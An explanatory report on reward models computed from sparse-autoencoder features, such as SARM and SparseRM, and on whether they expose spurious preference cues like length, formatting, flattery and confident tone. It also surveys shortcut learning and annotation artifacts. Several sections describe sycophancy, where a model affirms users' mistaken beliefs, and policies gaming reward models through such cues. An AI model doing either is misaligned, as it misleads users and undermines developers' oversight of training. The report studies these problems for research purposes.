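# Whether reward models built on interpretable features make spurious preference cues easier to catch

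## Reward models, spurious preference cues and sparse features

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, meant to predict which responses people prefer. Developers of AI assistants use these scores to train language models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score doesn't show why a response was rated highly. A high score may reflect an accurate and useful answer, or it may reflect the answer's length, bullet points or opening compliment. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to make the difference visible by computing the reward from sparse features, which are internal quantities of a network that each respond to a narrow range of texts and usually have a short description in plain English. Other groups broke down already trained reward models into such features. Both sets of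 researchers hope that a reviewer can see which properties of a response raised its score and notice when one of them should not have.

### From human choices to a score

The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label that records which of them a person chose. The reward model itself is usually a language model that outputs one number where it would otherwise predict the next word. The most common kind, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the Bradley-Terry reward model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published a method for ranking from paired comparisons in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

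P(people choose A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would give about 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

In training, each pair contributes a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). For the pair above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. In the second case, training adjusts the model to raise B's score relative to A's. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. A score therefore means little on its own and has to be compared with other scores for the same prompt.

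The formula also has no term for quality, so a reward model can lower its loss by using any property that separates chosen from rejected responses. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which 80% of the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones. A reward model can reach 80% accuracy on it by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and ignoring the prompt.

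Developers then use the finished reward model to improve the responses of a language model, called the policy. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Best-of-N sampling involves no further training. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

### When a cue is spurious

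A spurious cue is a property of a response that predicts the label in the data but is not what the reward is meant to track. Length is the most familiar one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) illustrates it with a question about the health benefits of exercise. A plain answer names three benefits in ten words, and a padded one makes much the same points in about forty. A second cue is flattery. The paper's flattering answer to the same question congratulates the user on an insightful question and adds almost nothing about exercise. A third is formatting. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) uses the term "format bias" for cases where a reward model gives different scores to responses with identical content, one in Markdown (the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists) and one in plain text. A fourth is confident tone, which *One Bias After Another* (Fein,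 Lamparth et al., 2026) isolates by putting a short admission of uncertainty in front of an otherwise unchanged answer.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition. It starts with a prompt and a list of measurable properties of a response, such as length, politeness and degree of hedging. A property on the list is spurious if it carries no further information about the expected true reward once the prompt and all the other properties are known. "True reward" means the quality that developers actually want, which nobody observes directly. Whether a property is spurious depends on the set of responses and on what else is on the list. For example, if the list omits factual detail, length may count as relevant because longer answers tend to contain more detail. Lamparth and colleagues add that preference data alone cannot fully determine which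 properties are spurious, so someone has to bring in a judgement or an experiment from outside the data.

Spurious cues are hard to catch partly because the same property can be legitimate for one prompt and spurious for another. A numbered list suits installation instructions but not a letter of condolence. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that some users ask for a long, detailed answer. In those cases, a longer response is better. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect users to want a long answer when they ask for an explanation suited to a five-year-old, but consider a direct answer enough when they ask what makes garlic spicy.

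Bu and colleagues also measured what happens when a correction ignores this distinction. An ordinary reward model failed on 64% of the pairs they classed as length-neutral and 19% of those they classed as length-sensitive. ODIN, an earlier method that splits the reward into a length part and a quality part and keeps only the quality part, reduced failures on the length-neutral pairs to 39% but raised them on the length-sensitive pairs to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 58%. They sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, which only roughly indicates what each prompt called for. Still, the results changed in the direction one would expect if length is sometimes a fair reason to choose a response.

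Whether a reward model should favour a confident tone depends on the answer as well as the prompt. Fein and colleagues propose that a correct direct answer should score at least as high as a correct hedged one, that both should score higher than any wrong answer, and that a hedged wrong answer should score higher than a direct wrong one. A reward model that always favours confidence ranks the correct answers properly but reverses the order of the wrong ones. For length, their test on school mathematics requires only that verbosity not raise a wrong answer above a correct one, which is also a narrower target than indifference.

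So when a feature described as "numbered lists" raises the score, the reviewer still has to check which prompts this happens on and whether the increase is justified there. The description and the positive effect alone are not evidence of a fault.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents a text at each layer as a long list of numbers, called dense activations. The usual explanation for why these are hard to read directly, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) repeat in *Position*, is that a single neuron tends to encode many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites the dense activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary.

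The version most relevant here is the TopK autoencoder of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Write x for the dense activations, z for the list of feature activations and x̂ for the reconstruction. Then:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The autoencoder subtracts a learned offset b from x, then multiplies the result by the encoder matrix E to give every feature in the dictionary a raw activation. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. The decoder D holds one direction for each feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of k directions, plus b. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖².

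The sparsity rule is the main reason the features are readable. Without it, a dictionary with more features than x has numbers could copy its input, and the result would be no more readable than before. Because TopK allows only k active entries, the SAE has to represent each text with a few features, and in practice many of them correspond to something a person can recognise. Earlier SAEs added to the loss a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty also produces zeros, but it shrinks the remaining activations, and researchers have to tune it to get the sparsity they want. With TopK, they set the number of active features directly.

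The SAE's training objective doesn't refer to human concepts, preferences or the reward. Flattery gets its own feature only if that helps to reconstruct the activations. Otherwise it may be spread over several features, or fall in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce, which can be large. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only as well as they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

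The features in a trained dictionary have no labels, and researchers now mostly use a language model to write them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run a large sample of text through the model being studied and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they show a language model 40 of these passages, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description. They then give a language model only the description and ask it to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. The description is poor if the model can't do this. They estimate that describing a million features costs $200.

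The descriptions are useful but quite fallible. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the strongest examples often gives a description that is too narrow, while sampling evenly across weak and strong ones can give one that is too broad to be informative. The short passages they used also suit features that react to a phrase better than features that depend on a long context, which is a drawback for anyone studying the length or overall tone of a response. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still got a high interpretability score because the scoring method did little to penalise false positives. Descriptions drawn from activating texts also cover only when a feature is active. Finding out how it affects a reward requires examining its weight or intervening on it.

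### Three uses of features

Researchers have put such dictionaries to work in three ways, and each supports a different sort of claim.

One approach is to compute the reward from the features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with SARM, whose score is the sum of each feature's activation times a learned weight. *SparseRM* (2025) also builds its reward on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, but first selects those most closely tied to the preference in question. For a set of questions about truthfulness, the selected features included ones described as "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". Because the score depends only on the features, any claim about their weights applies to the reward model itself.

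Another approach is to attach an SAE to an already trained reward model. Sun and colleagues look for features that respond to Markdown, ablate them by setting them to zero, and run the rest of the reward model on the altered reconstruction. *SAFER* (2025) encodes a reward model's activations on chosen and rejected responses and keeps the features rated most relevant to safety. Researchers can use this approach to examine reward models already in use, but whatever the SAE does not reconstruct may still affect the original score.

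An SAE can also describe preference data without a reward model. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) converts both responses in a pair into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's content, and fits an SAE to the difference between them. Each SAE has only 32 features, of which about four are active for a given pair. A language model names each feature from five pairs, and the paper keeps a name only if it matches the feature's activity on other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a response, holding the difference in word count constant. The paper distinguishes what a dataset can measure, meaning the ways its paired responses differ, from the preferences its labels express. Neither shows what a particular reward model has learned. If the labels strongly favour emojis, a model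 trained on them could learn to reward emojis, but one has to examine the model to find out whether it does.

### What it takes to catch a cue

"Catching a cue" can refer to four different tasks. The first is discovering a cue that nobody had in mind. Peng and colleagues mainly distinguish between discovering unknown concepts, which are the output of the analysis, and acting on known concepts, which are an input. Unknown concepts in their sense can include familiar things such as emojis, if nobody knew that emojis affect the reward model's score.

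To confirm a suspected cue, researchers must show that the reward model responds to the cue itself and not to something that accompanies it. Correlations are weak evidence because cues tend to occur together, so researchers use matched pairs, two versions of a response that differ as far as possible only in the cue being tested. Good pairs are hard to make. The padded answer about exercise from Bharadwaj and colleagues is also more technical than the short one, so the jargon could explain a higher score. To limit such side effects, they have a language model rewrite a response to add the cue, then rewrite the result to remove it, and they compare the two rewrites.

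Reliance on a cue can be measured as the share of matched pairs in which the version with the cue scores higher, or as the cue's coefficient in a linear approximation of the reward. Lamparth and colleagues stress that this coefficient depends on the responses used to estimate it and can change when the policy starts to write differently. Removing the cue means changing the reward model so that it no longer relies on the cue but keeps its legitimate judgements intact. The figures for ODIN show how easily removal can damage those judgements.

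Whether sparse features make spurious cues easier to catch depends on the method they are compared with, and the relevant alternatives differ by task. A reviewer who already suspects flattery can write matched pairs and score them with any reward model, without a feature dictionary. To remove a cue, a reviewer can use a linear probe, a single direction in the dense activations that tracks the cue. Fein and colleagues compute theirs by subtracting the average activations of examples without the cue from the average of examples with it. To discover unknown cues, people or a language model can read response pairs and propose differences. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to do best at discovery, but acknowledge that simple baselines have beaten SAEs in large tests on concepts chosen in advance. Those tests did not involve reward models. A fair comparison would also count the labelled examples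 each method needs and the hours a reviewer spends on feature descriptions that turn out to be wrong.

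## How a reward model built on sparse features works and what its scores reveal

SARM, the reward model of Zhang and colleagues, is the simplest case because its score is only a weighted sum of feature activations. A reviewer can therefore divide any score exactly among the features that produced it. Interpreting each share is harder because it depends on whether the feature's label correctly describes what activates the feature.

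### How SARM computes a score

Zhang and colleagues build SARM in two stages from Llama-3, a family of open language models. They first train a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from the middle layer, using 50 million passages of web text (about a billion tokens). Most SAEs learn from the activations at every token, but Zhang and colleagues use only the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because they want features that reflect the meaning of a passage rather than individual words.

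The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the layer has dense activations, and the number of features active at a time is 3/64 of the number of dense activations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, a layer has 4,096 dense activations, so the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time.

In the second stage, they discard every layer above the middle one, attach the SAE's encoder in their place and give each feature a weight wᵢ. The score of response y to prompt x is

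r(x, y) = Σ zᵢwᵢ

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the final token of the response. Zhang and colleagues then train SARM on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Training changes the feature weights and the language-model layers below the encoder, while the encoder itself stays frozen.

### Accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model loses accuracy when its score has to pass through 192 numbers. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores good responses above worse ones. SARM-4B, made from the lower half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, scored 73.6, the highest in the paper's comparison. Skywork's conventional reward model, about twice the size, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. On the public leaderboard, SARM-4B ranked 18th in December 2025, according to *SARM*, the released model's page by Zhang,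 Shi and colleagues. Two smaller versions, built from a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every other model in the paper's comparison.

Two variants of SARM-4B show how much the dictionary contributes. With a randomly initialized layer in place of the trained encoder, the score fell to 68.4. With an SAE trained on all tokens instead of sentence endings, it was 71.5. Nearly half of the drop to 68.4 came from Ties, one of the benchmark's six categories, which uses questions with several equally good answers. On mathematics, the random layer did slightly better than the trained encoder. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same shortened network with an ordinary linear head on its dense activations, so their results can't show whether the SAE itself lowers accuracy.

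Accuracy is also a poor guide to which dictionary would be easiest to audit. In tests on a smaller model, the dictionary ranged from 8 to 32 times the number of dense activations, and the number of active features ranged from 48 to 240. All the benchmark scores fell between 62.0 and 63.9, even though a reviewer would face very different lists of features in these versions.

### The named features and their weights

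To label the features, Zhang and colleagues ran the trained SARM on RM-Bench, a separate set of preference data, and collected the texts that activated each feature. They then asked GPT-4o to describe what each feature's texts had in common. The table lists eight of the ten features they present in detail.

| Label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | One of the example texts |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | A calculation that ends in a boxed answer |
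| General advice | +7.63 | A comparison of two books that ends "Happy reading!" |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | A warning never to ask for sensitive information by email |
| Guidance and support | +3.60 | An offer to chat about other topics |
| Violence and crime | −5.76 | Advice to flee the scene and dispose of the weapon |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
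| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | An instruction to delete evidence of hacking |
| Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 | A reminder that stealing is a risk |

Helpful content raises the score and harmful content lowers it, as one would hope. But the weights alone don't show how much each feature matters, because a feature's contribution also depends on its activation. A weight of 8 × 10⁻⁴ adds 0.08 to the score at an activation of 100 and 0.0008 at an activation of 1. Zhang and colleagues list the weights but not the typical activations or how often each feature fires.

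They also tested whether editing a weight changes the reward predictably. They took the feature most closely associated with safe responses in RM-Bench's safety data and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly. The scores of all other responses, including the rejected responses to the same prompts, hardly changed.

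The result shows that the feature is active mostly on the preferred safety responses, since changing a weight can't affect a response on which the feature is inactive, but it doesn't show which property of those responses activates the feature. Preferred responses to dangerous requests are often refusals, so a feature that detected the standard wording of a refusal could give the same result as one that detected safety. Zhang and colleagues report a shift in scores, not a change in accuracy. They also strengthened the feature, whereas removing a spurious cue would mean weakening one.

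Zhang and colleagues did not test length, formatting or flattery in their experiments. The features they present concern mathematics, advice, ethics and harm. Their overview diagram includes a feature labelled "Compliment", but its examples are texts about praise, such as advice to commend someone in a letter, rather than responses that flatter the user. RM-Bench contains versions of the same answers with different lengths and formatting, so it would have suited a test of style, but they used it only to label features and to find the safety feature.

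Zhang and colleagues published the final version in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. It covers the labelling, the weight edit and the benchmark, but still includes no experiments that train a policy. The "superior alignment performance" in its abstract refers to accuracy on RewardBench 2, which doesn't measure what happens when a policy is trained to produce high-scoring responses or best-of-N sampling selects them.

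### Dividing a score margin among features

Because SARM's score is a sum, the margin between two responses is a sum as well:

r(A) − r(B) = Σ wᵢ(zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B))

Each term is one feature's contribution to the margin. A feature that is equally active on both responses contributes nothing, however large its weight.

This invented example uses weights much larger than SARM's to keep the arithmetic simple. A user asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Response A is a bulleted list that ends with an offer of further help. Response B is two paragraphs with more detail about the law. The two responses differ in only five features.

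| Feature label (invented) | Weight | Activation on A | Activation on B | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | +0.20 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +0.20 |
| Bulleted lists | +0.20 | 4.0 | 0.0 | +0.80 |
| Legal information | +0.25 | 2.0 | 3.2 | −0.30 |
| Closing offer of help | +0.10 | 2.0 | 0.0 | +0.20 |
| Unsupported claims | −0.40 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| **Total** | | | | **+0.70** |

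A scores 1.7 and B scores 1.0, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 67% of the time. The reviewer can see that the feature labelled "Bulleted lists" contributes more than A's entire 0.7 margin. Setting that feature's weight to zero would change the margin to −0.10 and put B slightly ahead. Both the feature's contribution and the effect of removing it are exact. With a conventional reward model, the reviewer would see only the two scores and would have to think of formatting before testing for it.

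The table doesn't show whether the bullets caused the 0.80. To find out, the reviewer could rewrite A as prose with the same content and score it again. If the score falls by only 0.2, to 1.5, because the list feature's activation drops from 4 to 3, the feature responds mainly to something that remains in the prose, such as a sequence of steps, and its label is misleading. If the score instead falls by 1.1, to 0.6, formatting has a larger effect than the table suggests. The list feature accounts for 0.8 of that fall, and the other 0.3 comes from features whose labels don't mention formatting, perhaps because "Practical guidance" is also more active on lists. Feature splitting, where one concept is spread over several narrower features, could have the same effect.

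A matched-pair test like this works on any reward model, but with SARM the reviewer can also see which features changed between the two versions and therefore which weights to examine. Neither the table nor the test can show whether a list is a good way to answer this question. One pair is weak evidence of how the reward model treats lists in general.

A real margin would be harder to read. Each response activates 192 of SARM-4B's features, so up to 384 can contribute to the margin between two responses, many of them by small amounts. Some will have no label because Zhang and colleagues could interpret only part of the dictionary. They note that some features rarely fire and that their sample of texts was limited.

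### How far the labels can be trusted

The labels came from prompting GPT-4o for a brief explanation and a rating of how consistent the examples were. The prompt didn't include a check for whether a fixed phrase or formatting would explain the examples just as well. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) includes such a check. A language model is given ten texts that strongly activate a feature, and the feature counts as conceptual only if one concept fits at least six of them and no surface rule, such as a phrase, markup or punctuation, would be enough.

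Several of SARM's features might fail such a check. Besides the warning about email, the examples for "Ethical considerations" include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," a stock closing line with no ethical content. The examples for "Guidance and support" include a similar line. Both features about mathematics have some examples that end in boxed answers. The three examples for "General advice" have little subject matter in common, but all of them read like the final takeaway of a response. One sentence, about a programming approach that makes code easier to reuse, appears under both "General advice" and "Calculations and programming".

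These other readings are guesses, since only three examples are printed for each feature, but they matter for catching spurious cues. If the "Ethical considerations" feature rewards a polite closing line, a reviewer reading the labels will probably pass over it, because the label describes something a reward model should favour. A wrong label can therefore make a cue harder to notice than having no label would.

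Readers are especially likely to miss length as a cue, because SARM's activations can reflect the whole response, but most of the printed examples are only a sentence or two long.

Training may also have changed what the features respond to. The encoder is frozen, but the layers below it continue to learn from preference pairs, so its input changes. The loss does not reward those layers for keeping a feature's original meaning. If long responses win more often in the training data, the layers can lower the loss by activating any positively weighted feature more strongly on long responses, including one that originally detected calculations. A similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through a layer of named concepts, is called leakage. The variant with the random layer shows that this is possible in principle, because training brought it to 68.4 on RewardBench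 2 even though its features had no meaning to begin with.

Evidence from other models suggests that such changes can be large. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on several tasks and passed its activations through a frozen SAE trained on the original model. Chopra then compared the dense activations and the SAE features before and after fine-tuning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. After 2,000 examples, the dense activations at the middle layer still had a similarity of at least 0.99 on each of three tasks, while the similarity of the SAE features had fallen to between 0.83 and 0.91. At a later layer, the SAE features' similarity was as low as 0.56.

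These figures show that the model's features differed in which were active or how strongly, but not that any feature had changed its meaning. Small changes in the dense activations can switch a feature on or off if it is close to its threshold, and fine-tuning may legitimately lead a model to use a feature more. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found a narrower effect from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with the changes concentrated in a small subset of features.

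*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that, in models that match images with text, the original SAE dictionary "effectively collapses" on the fine-tuned model's activations. Penalizing changes from the original activations kept the SAE's reconstruction error low, although individual features could still change. SARM's training has no such penalty.

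Zhang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by labelling the features after training, so their labels describe what activates each feature in the finished reward model, at least on RM-Bench. But after preference training, the original SAE's training is no longer a reason to believe that each feature tracks a single concept. One could check this by collecting the texts that activate a feature before and after preference training and seeing whether the same description fits both sets. They do not report such a comparison.

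Even an accurate label for a feature doesn't establish what caused it to activate, because properties of responses tend to occur together. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) give an example from mathematical reasoning in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an SAE on a language model's activations on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at solving problems. Some features clearly separated the two groups, including one that responded to symbolic mathematics. These features could easily be taken for signs of good reasoning.

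The two groups also differed in form. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward attempts and 69% of the low-reward ones. A simple classifier ranked a high-reward attempt above a low-reward one about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, using only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the attempt had properly closed its reasoning section. A classifier that used the full text reached 84%. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. Their figures support a weaker version of this claim, since the full-text classifier still reached 83% after they removed the signs of a finished answer. The study is also small and reports single runs. It is still a reason for caution about SARM's mathematics features, whose examples also include boxed answers.

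### SparseRM

*SparseRM* leaves the language model unchanged and uses published SAEs, so it trains only a small network that produces the score.

The researchers first run preference pairs through the language model and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and count how often each feature is active at the last token of the chosen and the rejected responses. A feature active on 60% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones would get a separation score of 0.4. They keep the 128 features most skewed towards chosen responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones.

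Next, they compute the inner product of the dense activations with each selected feature's direction from the SAE's decoder, which measures how far the activations point in that direction. This turns a response into 256 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units converts these into a score, and training penalises the network whenever the chosen response doesn't score higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

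The method needs little data and computing power. The main experiments use about 1,000 training pairs for each task, and the network has 0.13 million trainable parameters, while the conventional reward models in the comparison have 39 to 108 million. The table shows the accuracy of several versions built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming are sets of safety preferences, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

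| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE feature activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| All dense activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions are only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate than random ones, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on choosing meaningful features. The full dense activations do as well or slightly better.

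The SAE directions worked slightly better than dense activations when the researchers used the reward model to train a policy. In each of up to five rounds, the policy wrote a better and a worse answer to each question. SparseRM discarded the pairs in which the supposedly better answer scored lower, and the policy learned from the rest. The final policy reached 79.9% on SafeRLHF, compared with 78.7% when the filter used dense activations and 78.1% with no filter. SparseRM led the dense version by less than one point on the other two tests. The researchers argue that the selected directions are less affected by the difference between the training pairs and the policy's own answers. Because the reward model only filtered pairs, the experiment doesn't show whether its scores would stay reliable if a policy were trained to maximize them.

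SparseRM avoids one of SARM's problems, because the language model doesn't change after the researchers select the features, but its scores are otherwise harder to interpret than SARM's. A feature's label describes the texts on which the encoder activates it, but SparseRM uses the projection onto the feature's direction, which can be large even when the feature is inactive. The hidden layer then combines the 256 projections, so no single weight gives a feature's effect on the score, and a reviewer can't divide a margin exactly among the features the way the landlord example does. Feeding the network the feature activations instead, which would have been closer to SARM, lowered accuracy by about two points on each task.

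The list of 256 selected features may still help people discover unknown cues, because it is short enough to read in full. But the selection method can't separate cues from quality. It picks any feature that is more common on one side of the preference data, which can include features for length or politeness. One feature selected for truthfulness is labeled "Concluding or summarizing statements". It may reflect how the true answers in the dataset happened to end, but the researchers didn't run the matched-pair tests that could confirm this.

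## What research on shortcuts and dataset artifacts leads us to expect

SparseRM's feature for concluding statements may only reflect how the true answers in one dataset happened to end. Language researchers use the term "annotation artifact" for patterns like this, which people accidentally introduce when they write or label a dataset. Research on artifacts began years before anyone built a reward model on sparse features, and it suggests which cues such a model will learn and how far a list of named features will help a reviewer find them.

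### Artifacts and shortcuts

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write a second sentence for each of the three cases. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier reached 67% accuracy on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 34%. It reached about 53% on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts.

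The classifier had learned the workers' writing habits. Many workers contradicted a premise by adding a negation, so "nobody" and "never" pointed to a contradiction. Sentences that the premise neither implied nor contradicted often stated a purpose and tended to be longer. Some habits probably came from the instructions, where the example described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors" and said puppies were running "to catch a stick".

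Models that saw both sentences seem to have used the same patterns. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested was right on 93% of the SNLI examples that the one-sentence classifier had solved and on 73% of the rest, though part of that gap may exist because the remaining examples are harder. Filtering out the patterns is also difficult because it can create new ones. If one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word appears mostly under the other two labels and becomes a new artifact. This can happen even if every example in the dataset is correct, so a reviewer who checks examples one at a time can miss the problem.

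*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected similar failures from many fields under one definition. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, size and location all predicted the label perfectly. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

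A test set with the stars and moons in their usual corners can't show which rule the network learned, no matter how many pictures it contains. For the same reason, high accuracy on held-out preference pairs from the same annotators isn't evidence that a reward model ignores length.

### Length, formatting and agreement in preference data

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for a length shortcut in three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD consists of synthetic preferences between dialogue responses. They trained one reward model on each dataset and another on a balanced version of it, in which longer and shorter responses won equally often. To measure a model's reliance on length, they correlated its scores for eight responses to the same prompt with the lengths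 of those responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of its scores with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

WebGPT has the smallest length imbalance of the three datasets, yet its reward model relied on length the most. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to the models learning little from most pairs and becoming confident mainly on pairs where the longer response was preferred. When the models were confidently wrong, they had usually favored the longer response. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation between length and reward on two datasets but lowered accuracy considerably, and it hardly changed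 the correlation on RLCD. A dataset can therefore pass a simple check for length bias and still produce a length-biased reward model.

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the length-trained policy's answers to the original policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward model. On the other two datasets, the length reward did one percentage point better than the learned one. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may favour length themselves, so these win rates are weak evidence about quality. But the results do show that a reward model can look useful in a common evaluation while contributing hardly more than a length counter.

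*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested how formatting affects preference models by removing a pattern, such as bold text or a list, from responses and having several models compare the two versions. Each pattern had 200 pairs, and a model that ignored the pattern would prefer each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 90% of pairs and the version with emojis in 87%. Two open reward models, ArmoRM and FsfairX, preferred bold text in more than 95% of pairs but differed on other patterns. ArmoRM showed no preference for or against lists, and FsfairX preferred the version with emojis only 15% of the time. Reviewers therefore can't assume that the cues they find in one reward model will apply to another. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several known biases, preferred lists more often than the original did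 (84% of pairs, compared with 69%).

*From Lists to Emojis* also reports that a small amount of data can create such a bias. When the researchers deleted every training example that contained a list, the resulting reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. When they then added pairs in which the version with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the training data, that figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen pairs from such a dataset would have only about an even chance of seeing at least one of the added pairs.

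The early evidence on flattery and agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They define sycophancy as seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by confirming a mistaken belief. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, on 23 named properties, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these comparisons correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of held-out pairs, close to the roughly 72% reached by a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive properties, though not always the first, and no single property changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also chose truthful responses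 more often, all else equal.

This regression is a precursor of feature-based reward models because it also predicts preferences from a weighted sum of readable properties. But the researchers chose the 23 properties in advance, so the regression could only measure cues someone had already thought of.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing response scored higher far less often, though still 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure is weak evidence that the model favors agreement, because it could largely reflect detail and polish. The bare corrections gave no details, while the agreeing responses were the best of 4,096 attempts according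 to a similar preference model. Selecting responses with the Claude 2 preference model also had mixed effects on sycophancy, reducing some forms of it.

Recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than these results implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly each response validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgements in five countries.

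Much of the preference was also reasonable. When users made a correct factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favor agreement in general. The recent paper *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy as forms of one shortcut problem. Tests of current reward models still find several of these biases.

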